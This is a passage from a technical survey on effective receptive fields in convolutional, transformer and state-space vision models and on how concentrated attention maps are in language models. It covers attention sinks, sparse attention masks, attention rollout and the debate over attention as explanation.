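| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 / 61 | 77.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 / 59 | 78.3% |

The measured field does not grow between 50 and 152 layers, although the square-root law for a plain stack predicts growth by a factor of about 1.7. Kim and colleagues conclude that the field saturates with depth. Skip connections may explain part of this, since most of the gradient in a deep residual network travels along short paths. Image size may explain another part. A 224-pixel image extends only 112 pixels from its centre, so 12% of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 60 pixels lies outside it. For ResNet-34, 43% lies outside. The width of the curve therefore has to be estimated from its middle, and the fit was indeed worst for ResNet-34.

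At the resolution these classifiers were built for, the last layer draws on most of the image, so the small share of the theoretical field that the ERF occupies is a poor measure of how much of the image a network uses. A wide field also does not imply a good classifier, since ResNet-34 has the widest field of the nine and the second-lowest accuracy.

The same architecture can have a different effective receptive field after further training. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects, the standard deviation of ResNet-34's field fell from about 97 to 80 pixels. They measured the new field on Caltech-101 images, so part of the change may come from the images rather than the weights.

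### The dead pixel test

To find pixels that have little influence on a network's output, Kim and colleagues compute gradients backward from the classification score instead of a central feature and accumulate them over many images. Since an object may appear anywhere, adjacent pixels should have about the same average influence on the score. In ResNets, however, the maps showed a checkerboard in which pixels with strong influence sat next to pixels with weak influence. Kim and colleagues describe the weak pixels as partially dead.

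The pattern comes from windows of odd width that move two pixels at a time. A window three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two windows, but pixel 4 falls in only one. In two dimensions, some pixels fall in four windows, others in two or one. ResNets also use 1×1 convolutions with a stride of 2, which use only one position in four. The differences accumulate over successive layers.

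With a window four pixels wide and a stride of 2, every pixel falls in exactly two windows along each axis. Kim and colleagues therefore widened the trained kernels by adding a row and a column of zeros. This changes nothing at first, but the zeros can become useful weights during fine-tuning, after which the checkerboard disappeared.

Widening the kernels lowered ResNet-101's accuracy on Caltech-101 from 95.3% to 94.1%, with similar drops for two other networks. Kim and colleagues suggest that uneven sensitivity acts as a form of regularisation, because shifting an image by one pixel changes the network's response to it. Widening the kernels helped on a task that depended on a small detail, which was to classify an 8×8 square, placed at random in a photograph, as black or red. The standard ResNet-101 took an average of 28 passes through the training data to reach 90% accuracy, while the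 version with widened kernels took 10.

### Gradients and occlusion

An occlusion test measures influence by covering part of the image, for instance with a grey square, and recording how much the output changes. For a network with ReLU, the result is closely related to the gradient. Kim and colleagues write the output $y$ for a given image as

$$y = \sum_d \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_d}\, x_d + C,$$

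where the gradients and the constant $C$ depend on the image. As long as covering some pixels does not switch any ReLU on or off, the output changes by the sum of each pixel's gradient times the change in its value. The two methods can then disagree in two ways. If a pixel is already grey, covering it with grey has no effect, however large its gradient. And if a unit subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, both have large gradients, but covering the pair in a uniformly bright area changes nothing because the two effects cancel.

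Gradient maps and occlusion tests disagree more when ReLUs do switch. Suppose two patches each contribute 0.8 to a score that cannot exceed 1. Their sum is 1.6, so a small change to either has no effect, and the gradient map is zero at both. Covering one patch lowers the score to 0.8, and covering both lowers it to 0. An occlusion test that covers one patch at a time therefore shows a drop of only 0.2 for each, a fifth of their joint effect. This matters most for objects that a network can recognise from several parts, since it may not need any particular one.

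Occluding part of a photograph with a grey square adds edges that the network may react to. A square 16 pixels wide also covers strong and weak pixels together, so it would not reveal the checkerboard that the dead pixel test finds. If both methods give a small region, the evidence for soft locality on that image is better than either gives alone, though neither covers all the changes an attacker could make.

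### Large kernels

Since the ERF grows faster with kernel size than with depth, a few large kernels should widen it more than many small ones. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, built RepLKNet on this principle, with kernels of up to 31×31 pixels. They compared it with ResNets on 50 ImageNet photographs enlarged to 1024×1024 pixels. For each network, they found the smallest central area that contains a given share of the total contribution to the central output:

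| Network | 20% of contribution | 50% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 0.9% of the image | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 11.2% | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 16.3% | 43.2% | 98.6% |

If every pixel contributed equally, half of the contribution would come from half of the image. By this measure, RepLKNet-31 is hardly local. Its area is 18 times as large as ResNet-101's at the 20% threshold, but only about four times as large at 99%. The first two columns support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that adding layers to ResNet-101 does little to enlarge the field, but at 99% the area grows by half.

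The numbers also overstate how evenly the influence is spread, because Ding and colleagues take a logarithm before computing the areas. They sum the positive gradients $P$ over all images and colour channels and use $\log_{10}(P + 1)$ as a pixel's contribution, which shrinks large values more than small ones. If the summed gradients form a Gaussian with a peak of 1,000, half of their total lies within 1.2 standard deviations of the centre, but half of the total contribution lies within 2.1, an area three times as large. If the peak were far below 1, the logarithm would hardly alter the shape. The result therefore depends on the overall scale of a network's gradients and, because the gradients are summed and not averaged, on the number of images.

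A comparison with the fits by Kim and colleagues gives an idea of the size of this effect. Their Gaussian for ResNet-101 has a standard deviation of 60 pixels, which puts half of its influence in a central square 126 pixels wide. The 3.2% that Ding and colleagues report for the same network corresponds to a square about 183 pixels wide. The logarithm could account for this gap, although the two groups also used different images and resolutions. It is less likely to account for the whole difference between ResNet-101 and RepLKNet-31, whose 43.2% corresponds to a square 673 pixels wide.

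Large kernels also spread their weight unevenly. Ding and colleagues put 13×13 kernels into MobileNet V2, a small convolutional network, and summed the absolute weights at each position after training. The total was largest at the centre and generally decreased outwards. Later designs used kernels wider than 31 pixels. *Large Separable Kernel Attention* (2023) reports that SLaK's developers found that RepLKNet's performance levelled off at such sizes, and that they replaced the square kernel with two strips of 51×5 and 5×51 pixels. One such layer reaches far along rows and columns but not along diagonals.

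### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) can combine information from the whole image in its first layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, reports that some attention heads (the parallel attention maps within a layer) already cover most of the image in the lowest layers of trained ViTs, while others stay local. Raghu and colleagues measured ERFs layer by layer and found that they were local and grew gradually in ResNets, whereas in ViTs they were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network.

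Even then, the patch at the output's own position kept a strong influence, which Raghu and colleagues attribute to the skip connections. When they measured the receptive field just before a skip connection added the old vector back in, that patch had far less influence.

A field with a sharp peak and a broad, low background is hard to summarise with one threshold. Suppose each of the 256 pixels in the central patch of a 224×224 image has an influence of 1, and every other pixel has an influence of 0.04. The cut-off that Luo and colleagues use, 4.55% of the central value, keeps only the central patch, which is 0.5% of the image, and excludes pixels that together account for 89% of the influence. For transformers, the share of total influence is a much safer criterion than a fraction of the peak.

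Training also affects the two architectures differently. A convolutional network's field widens with depth even when its weights are random. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) measured the spread of the gradients in each layer of a ViT trained on retinal waves, the patterns of activity that cross the retina before birth. The field grew from layer to layer in trained models but barely grew in untrained ones, so the widening in a ViT is learned.

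### State-space models

State-space vision models, such as those based on Mamba, process the patches of an image as a sequence. They carry a running summary from one patch to the next, and the influence of earlier patches fades along the way. Their fields therefore depend on the order in which they scan the image. Suppose a model reads an image of 14×14 patches row by row and retains 90% of its summary at each step. The patch to the left of the current one is one step back and has a weight of 0.9. The patch directly above is 14 steps back and has a weight of 0.23, although it is just as close in the image. (Mamba models adjust the rate of fading to the input, so the real pattern is less regular.)

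Recent measurements show directional patterns in the effective receptive fields of Mamba-based vision models. *VisionHOPE* describes the field of Vim-S as strongly directional on 512×512 images. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) finds that VMamba-T has a global field with a cross-shaped artefact, which it attributes to the direction of the scans. A model that scans along both rows and columns favours patches in its own row and column because they are only a few steps away in one of the scans. In image restoration, *Contrast* (2025) reports a similar preference for horizontal and vertical features in MambaIR, whose field is otherwise global, and a more local field in the transformer it was compared with.

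A scan in only one direction makes part of the image unreachable. *SF-Mamba* examined MambaVision, which combines convolutions with a one-way scan, up to the Mamba blocks in its third stage. At that point, a patch receives information from later patches (those lower in the image) only through the convolutions, so the model is strictly local in that direction and softly local in the other.

These comparisons describe heat maps in words that depend on what was measured. *MFil-Mamba* calls the field of DeiT-S, a standard vision transformer, global with a strong centre. *VisionHOPE*, which measures the field at the second block, describes it as concentrated around the centre. Both describe ResNet-50 as local, although the fits by Kim and colleagues imply that its last layer draws on most of a 224-pixel image. "Local" in such a figure is relative to the image size and to the other networks in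 the same row.

### Architecture or data

Since even networks with global attention often favour the centre, their locality may come from the training images. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues tested this on denoisers in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025). They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a convolutional U-Net and a diffusion transformer in which every patch can attend to every other. They measured the gradient of the central output pixel with respect to the input at successive noise levels, averaged over 32 samples. The two networks had similar receptive fields, and both resembled that of the best linear denoiser.

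This field is local for ordinary photographs because of their principal components, the uncorrelated patterns of variation in a dataset. The best linear denoiser keeps the patterns that are much stronger than the noise and suppresses the weaker ones. In varied photographs, the strong patterns are smooth waves and the weak ones are fine detail, so the denoiser in effect averages each pixel with its neighbours. For centred photographs of faces, Lukoianov and colleagues found that the field's shape also depended on the position of the output pixel, with different shapes near the left eye and at the centre of the image.

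To alter the pixel statistics, they added a faint letter W in a random colour to the same place in every CIFAR-10 image. All pixels of the W shifted together, so each carried information about the others. A U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped field at noise levels well below the strength of the added signal. Data can thus give a convolutional network a nonlocal field, but only within the network's theoretical field, which here had to be large enough to contain the W.

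Lukoianov and colleagues also predicted the output of a trained U-Net with a formula that uses receptive fields computed from pixel covariances in the data. On CIFAR-10, the formula explained 59% of the variation in the output. An earlier formula by Kamb and Ganguli, which uses square patches fitted to a trained network, explained 30%. A second U-Net, trained from a different random start, explained 85%. Pixel covariances therefore explain much of the U-Net's output, but substantially less than a second trained network does. Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied simple architectures and assumed that the receptive field does not vary with the input image.

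The evidence suggests that architecture affects effective receptive fields more in classifiers than in denoisers. ResNet-101 and RepLKNet-31 were both trained on ImageNet, but their fields differ greatly in size. The checkerboard pattern in ResNets follows the strides, and the cross in VMamba follows the scanning order. Nothing in the photographs would produce either pattern. Architecture probably matters more in classifiers because many different sets of pixels may be enough to recognise a dog, whereas a denoiser's training target largely determines how much weight each pixel should get.

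Convolutional networks have locality built into their early layers, but vision transformers (ViTs) need enough images to learn it. Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs trained on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images, had both local and global attention heads in their lowest layers. The same architectures trained only on the much smaller ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in those layers, and they were also much less accurate.

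## How concentrated attention maps are in trained transformers

Language models also learn concentrated attention. On long texts, most of their attention weights are tiny, and a few per cent of the tokens often receive most of the total weight. But a large weight does not always mean the output depends on that token's content. Many heads, for example, put most of their weight on the first token, which often carries no information about the text.

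### From scores to weights

Softmax is the usual name for the formula that turns scores into attention weights. Because it uses exponentials, the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{ik}).$$

A token whose score is 5 lower than another's gets 1/148 of its weight. If the score is 20 lower, it gets about one part in 500 million, but no finite difference makes the weight exactly zero. (On a computer, 32-bit arithmetic does round the exponential to zero once a score trails the highest by more than about 104.)

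One token needs a larger lead to dominate a longer text, because every additional token adds to the sum. Suppose that its score exceeds those of the other $n-1$ tokens by $g$, and that the others are all equal. Its weight $a$ and the lead it needs for that weight are

$$a = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}, \qquad g = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} + \ln(n-1).$$

| Tokens | Lead needed for 50% | Lead needed for 90% | Weight with a lead of 9.1 |
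| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 0.9% |

For each tenfold increase in text length, the top score's lead over the others must grow by about 2.3 to keep the same attention weight. If the scores in a row can never differ by more than a fixed amount, the largest possible weight must shrink towards zero as the text grows. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that this happens in transformers. A finite vocabulary limits how far the scores can spread, so attention over the whole text cannot stay sharp at every length.

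A small group of tokens can receive most of the weight without such large leads. If the scores in a long row follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the top fraction $p$ of the tokens receives a share of $\Phi(\sigma - \Phi^{-1}(1-p))$ of the weight. The top 5% receive 26% of it when $\sigma = 1$, 64% when $\sigma = 2$ and 91% when $\sigma = 3$. These shares do not depend on the length of the text, but the number of tokens in the top 5% grows with it.

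### Measures of concentration

The entropy of a row measures how widely its weight is spread:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}.$$

The entropy $H_i$ of the attention weights in row $i$ is zero if one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ if all $n$ tokens have equal weight, so $e^{H_i}$ is an effective number of tokens. Another common measure is the combined share of the $k$ largest weights.

Two attention rows can have the same entropy even when their top tokens hold very different shares of the weight. Suppose one token holds half the weight in a row of 10,000 and the other 9,999 share the rest equally. The entropy is 5.3 nats, the same as for a row that spreads its weight evenly over 200 tokens. But the top 200 tokens hold only 51% of the weight in the first row and all of it in the second.

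Some researchers instead count the weights below a fixed threshold, but this measure depends heavily on text length. With a threshold of 0.001, attention spread evenly over 10,000 tokens counts as completely sparse, because every weight is 0.0001. Models therefore need to be compared on texts of the same length. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models this way at several lengths between 512 and 8,192 tokens. At every length, models trained on longer sequences had more weights below the threshold and lower entropy.

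### Masks for BERT

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues cite *SparseBERT* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that attention is sparse in practice. BERT is an early transformer for text in which every token can attend to the tokens before and after it. Shi and colleagues trained a BERT model together with a mask to find out which positions in the attention map the model needed. They did not measure how concentrated BERT's ordinary attention maps are.

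Shi and colleagues used a model with 12 layers that read 128 tokens at a time. For each head, they gave every pair of positions a trainable number between 0 and 1, shared across all layers. A low number suppressed attention from one position to the other. After pre-training on books and Wikipedia, the numbers were highest for neighbouring tokens and also high for the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input. They were lowest on the diagonal, where a token attends to itself. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the skip connection, which already carries each token's own vector forward. When they removed the diagonal, the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 83.9, compared with 83.8 for full attention.

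A penalty for every position left open made the masks sparse. In one version, the special tokens stayed connected to all others, and every other connection depended only on the distance and direction between the two tokens. A mask of this kind removed about 91% of the positions, leaving each token about 11 of the 128 on average. With it, the model scored 80.9 on GLUE, 2.9 points below full attention. Its accuracy on a sentiment task barely changed (92.5% against 92.9%), but on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 69.0% to 63.2%. Two well-known hand-designed masks did slightly worse overall: Longformer's scored 80.1 with 89% of positions removed, and BigBird's scored 79.4 with 93% removed.

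The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to work with few connections with only a modest drop in performance. It provides less evidence about whether the tokens that matter can be far away and vary from text to text, as the soft-locality argument for transformers requires, because each mask was the same for every text and the most important positions were mostly adjacent.

*Breaking BERT* (Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno, 2022) took a BERT model pretrained with full attention and applied attention masks only during fine-tuning. Each token kept about two connections, which led to its neighbours, grammatically related words, words with similar meanings or random tokens, depending on the mask. Two connections per token amount to a sparsity of 78% on CoLA, a grammar task whose sentences average nine tokens, and 94% on MNLI, whose sentence pairs average 35.

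On CoLA, masking up to the last four layers made almost no statistically detectable difference over five runs. Masking the early layers lowered accuracy sooner, and masks throughout the network did clear damage. On MNLI, training became unstable once the masks covered more than a few layers, and accuracy dropped to the level of always giving the most common answer. Neighbour masks generally held up best. Random masks split the average MNLI input into more than nine unconnected groups of tokens, which may explain part of the harm they did.

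Brahma and colleagues suggest that the last layers could be made sparse "or even eliminated". If so, the later layers may tolerate masks because they contribute little to these tasks, rather than because each of their outputs depends on a few particular tokens. The inputs in both BERT studies were also so short that two or eleven tokens were a substantial part of the text.

### Language models with long texts

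Most recent measurements come from developers of faster attention methods, who want to know which tokens a model can skip. *You Only Index Once* (2026) reports that 2,048 selected tokens, one in 16, held roughly 80% of the weight that full attention assigns. The 2,048 tokens with the highest weights must hold at least as much. If the scores before softmax were normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 2.4 would put 80% of the weight on the top sixteenth of tokens. The other 31,000 or so tokens share the remaining 20%, an average of less than 0.001% each.

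*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) finds stronger concentration. The tokens its method selected held about 95% to 98% of the attention weight averaged over heads, although only 56% to 66% of them were among the true top $k$. The selection therefore included the few tokens with large weights, and its errors were mostly among tokens with tiny weights. In a prompt with one fact hidden in a long text, most of the weight was on the task description, the question and the fact itself. These tokens were spread across the prompt, so a window around the current token would have missed some of them.

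Concentration varies by layer and head. *ProxyAttn* (2025) examined one of Meta's Llama models on texts of 8,000 tokens. The first layer spread its weight widely. In the other layers, the 1,024 tokens given the most weight by one head usually received much of the weight in the other heads too, and the heads differed more in how concentrated their attention was than in which tokens received it. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) measured the average distance over which each head attends in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Some heads attended mostly to recent tokens and others much further back, and this division changed little between texts of 4,000 and 100,000 tokens. Each head's distance was also related to a property of its weight matrices that one can compute without any text. Training therefore seems to largely determine which heads attend far back, although the individual tokens they attend to depend on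 the text.

How concentrated attention is also depends on the task. *Learning When to Attend* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that selects at each token whether to attend to the whole text or only to a local part. It rarely used the whole text when recalling an isolated item, and used it more often when finding and ranking relevant passages. It used the whole text most often when inferring a task from examples in the prompt, because many tokens then required comparisons between distant examples.

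### Accuracy after dropping tokens

In *The Sparse Frontier*, Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much attention computation a model can skip before its answers get worse. They applied six sparse attention methods to Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 without retraining the models, on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each method estimates which tokens or blocks of tokens will receive high attention weights and skips the rest.

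The models lost little accuracy on questions about a single passage when 95% of the attention computation was removed. Accuracy fell substantially at 80% to 90% removal when they had to find several separate facts. On tasks that required following a chain of facts or processing most of the text, some methods reduced accuracy after removing only 50% to 67%.

Longer texts tolerated the removal of a higher percentage of tokens. With 95% removed, accuracy fell by about 33% relative to full attention at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. But the number of tokens kept also rose, from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200. When about 1,600 tokens were kept, the relative loss grew from roughly 20% at 16,000 tokens to 26% at 32,000. A longer text therefore needs more tokens in total, but a smaller share of them, for the same relative accuracy.

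When accuracy drops after a method leaves out tokens, the method may have left out the wrong ones, so the drop does not prove that the answer depended on many tokens. Methods that permanently deleted tokens while generating an answer did worse than one that kept them all in memory and chose which to use at each step, since a token can become relevant later.

High coverage of the attention weight did not guarantee good answers either. FlexPrefill, one of the six methods, keeps adding tokens until they hold a set share of the weight. It did no better than a similar method with a fixed budget, and sometimes did worse. Nawrot and colleagues suspect that a few tokens with very high weights make up most of that share, so the method misses useful information spread across the many tokens with low weights. *You Only Index Once* also cautions that closely matching the full attention weights does not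 ensure the same quality of language modelling.

### Attention sinks

The weights in each row must sum to one even when no token is relevant to the current one. Most language models learn to put the surplus on the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts weight from many others regardless of its meaning.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their weight on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads did so on natural texts of 64 tokens, and 91% did so on random tokens. Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 80% on the Llama 3.1 family. It was met by 46% of heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

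To see why this weight can have little effect, one has to look at what it multiplies. A head's output for token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

where the value vector $v_j$ is token $j$'s vector after a learned linear map. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Suppose that the sink has 80% of the weight and a value vector of length 0.05, while the other tokens have value vectors of length 1. The sink then adds a vector of length 0.04 to the output, whereas the others can add up to 0.2 with a quarter of its weight.

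In models that write from left to right, the first token receives no information from later tokens. If it is always the same marker, its value vectors are the same for every text. An attention head's output can include this constant, which contains no information about the text.

The amount of weight on the sink does depend on the text. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the marker otherwise. Because the marker has the shortest value vector, attending to it effectively switches the head off. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) supports this explanation. A gate that scales a head's output according to the current token's vector removed the sinks, but a gate with a fixed setting did not.

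A model can depend heavily on the presence of an attention sink even if the sink's content is irrelevant. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the beginning-of-sequence marker always in first place. When they removed the marker, the sink disappeared and the validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. In Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the other tokens' vectors much more without the marker, because the sink was no longer keeping attention weight away from the changed word.

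Sinks can make an attention map look far more local than it is. If a sink holds 80% of a row and 2,000 other tokens share the remaining 20% equally, the entropy corresponds to only 7.5 effective tokens. If the sink is left out and the other weights are rescaled, the effective number is 2,000. Sinks also inflate the share of weight in the top $k$ tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in a model with 15 billion parameters. With a sink of that size, a set of tokens that includes the sink and holds 80% of the row's weight holds only 62% of the weight outside the sink.

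Qiu and colleagues reduced the first token's share of attention to 4.8% by adding a gate to each head, so attention maps from gated models may be easier to interpret. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce this reduction, but their models had only about one million parameters.

Some sinks carry content. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in DINOv2, a vision transformer. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these vectors to zero had little effect on the final patch vectors. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. Removing their contribution had a clear effect. Such a sink can collect information about the whole image and pass it on.

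Language models may have similar sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks can attract much weight and often gather information from the preceding words. It proposes identifying empty sinks by their high weight and short value vector. For models that process images and text together, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. A high weight therefore doesn't show whether a sink carries information, and one has to measure the value vector or change it and observe the result.

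### Imposed sparse attention

Training can make attention weights tiny, but an architecture can also set them to exactly zero by masking, which replaces the excluded scores with minus infinity before the softmax. The simplest mask is a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers use a window of 1,024 tokens, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models also have layers with sliding windows.

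Other open models select what to attend to based on the content of the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that compresses groups of adjacent tokens into single entries. For each token, a small component called the indexer scores the entries, and the attention layer uses only the $k$ highest-scoring ones. Raschka, a writer on machine learning, explains that these layers alternate with others that compress 128 positions into each entry and attend to all the entries. Both types of layer also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

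The larger model, V4-Pro, selects 1,024 entries per token, according to Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries and 20 use the heavier compression. One million tokens yield 250,000 lightly compressed entries, according to vLLM, a project that develops software for running language models. V4-Pro thus selects about 0.4% of them in each lightly compressed layer. The heavily compressed layers read about 7,800 entries that cover the entire text, so the model as a whole excludes no earlier token.

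Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has 40 layers. The first two use sliding windows, and the rest use a newer form of compressed sparse attention. Kimi K3, another recent open model, replaces the attention map with a running summary of fixed size in 69 of its 93 layers, so those layers have no softmax weights to measure. The other 24 attend to the whole text.

A fixed mask makes a single layer strictly local. With a window of 1,024 tokens, nothing an attacker writes outside the window can change a token's output in that layer. Stacking such layers extends their reach, as it does with convolutions. The masks in SparseBERT also make each layer strictly local, except at the special tokens, which attend to everything.

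A mask chosen from the input gives no such guarantee, even though it also produces exact zeros. Suppose a layer keeps the two highest-rated entries, and three entries have ratings of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The third entry gets no weight, and a tiny change to it has no effect, so its gradient through the attention layer is zero. But if a larger change raises its rating to 2.1, the third entry replaces the second and may alter the output considerably. The indicator for strict locality must therefore mark every entry that the indexer could select, just as it must mark every node that an attacker could connect to a graph. If the layer selects from the whole preceding text, the indicator must mark every earlier token.

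Some attention functions, such as the softmax replacement in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026), can assign exact zeros without a separate indexer. These zeros can also disappear when the input changes if they depend on the scores.

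## From attention weights to the dependence of the whole network

A network's output can depend on a token even when the token's weight in one attention map is near zero. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes 144 maps for every text, and the output depends on all of them and on the operations between them. Each weight multiplies a vector, so a token's contribution also depends on the length of that vector. Skip connections carry a token's own content past the attention, and from the second layer on, each head's input vectors already contain content from other tokens.

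### Weights and vector lengths

Attention sinks show that a head can put most of its weight on a token that contributes almost nothing to its output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured how common this is in BERT by multiplying each token's weight by the length of its value vector after the head's final linear map. On 992 Wikipedia passages, this length typically varied by about 22% around its mean within a head. For most tokens it had almost no relation to the weight (a rank correlation of −0.06), so the weights are a noisy but not systematically biased measure of the contributions. For the token that separates two passages, the correlation was −0.69, and its large weights mostly multiplied short vectors. BERT also shortened the vectors of common words, which the attention weights barely reflect. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75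 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its weight.

Discounting sinks makes a head look less local, but discounting common words makes it look more local, because the influence is then concentrated on fewer tokens. Vector lengths are also an incomplete measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel.

### The skip connection

After each attention step, a transformer adds the token's old vector to the attention output and normalises the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated how much of the new vector comes from other tokens. The answer depends on what the calculation includes:

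| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights only | 97% | 96% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85% | 84% |
| Weights, with the skip connection assumed to count for half | 49% | 48% |
| Weights, lengths and the actual skip connection | 22% | 20% |
| The same, with normalisation | 19% | 16% |

A layer of BERT replaces less than a fifth of a token's vector with content from other tokens, although its attention weights alone would imply that it replaces nearly all of it. These small shares still add up over many layers. If a token keeps 81% of its own content at each of 12 layers, about 8% is left at the end, compared with 0.02% if it keeps half at each layer. This arithmetic is rough because it treats vector lengths as shares and leaves out the feed-forward networks that transform each vector between attention steps.

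### Multiplying the maps

Suppose that a text has three tokens and a network has two layers with the same attention map, in which each token attends only to itself and the one before it:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output comes from token 3, which gives token 1 a weight of zero in both layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to follow content through the layers, which they call attention rollout. They average each map with the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and then multiply the results:

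$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.64 & 0.36 & 0 \\ 0.12 & 0.39 & 0.49 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the bottom row of $A^2$, token 1's share of the output is 12%. In the first layer, 40% of token 2's new vector comes from token 1, and in the second layer, 30% of token 3's vector comes from token 2, so the share is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. This result depends heavily on the assumed strength of the skip connection. Token 1's share would be 48% without a skip connection and 2% with one that carries 80%. The measurements on BERT suggest that the skip connection carries more than the one half assumed here, so rollout probably overstates how quickly content spreads in that model.

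Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with an ablation test on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the predicted probability. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for attention weights in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed, the raw weights did nearly as well, at 0.69. Rollout did much worse on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Its correlation with input gradients there was 0.13, against 0.09 for the raw weights.

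A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from the output back to each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so in the example token 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.12. Flow agreed with the gradients somewhat better than rollout did on the verb task (0.61 against 0.54), but it takes far more computation on long texts.

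Both methods need care in models that write from left to right. Information in such a model can only move forward, so multiplying many maps concentrates the weight on the first tokens. With ten layers instead of two, the example would assign about 90% of the output to token 1. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for it. *AtMan* (2023) reports a different distortion in a generative model that reads images, where rollout produced large artefacts at the last two image patches.

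Composition also means that removing a token from view may not remove its influence. To save memory, some systems cache only the vectors computed for the most recent stretch of a text. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out that earlier layers produced these vectors, so they can contain information from tokens that are no longer cached. The method in *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) hides early tokens from the deeper layers, on the grounds that lower layers have already passed those tokens' content forward.

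Rollout tracks how content moves between tokens but treats the attention weights as fixed. In the example, token 1 also changes the vector of token 2, and so may change how much token 3 attends to token 2. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as an approximation of how attention spreads content, not an exact account of the network's internal vectors. A gradient includes both the content passed through the weights and the effect of changes in the weights themselves. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) uses the length of the gradient to measure how much each input token contributes to any internal vector. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) extends the measure to single heads, making it possible to compare the positions a head attends to with the input tokens that influence it.

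### The dispute over attention as explanation

The gap between weights and influence was also central to a dispute over whether attention explains a network's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that, across a range of language tasks, attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different weights could produce equivalent predictions.

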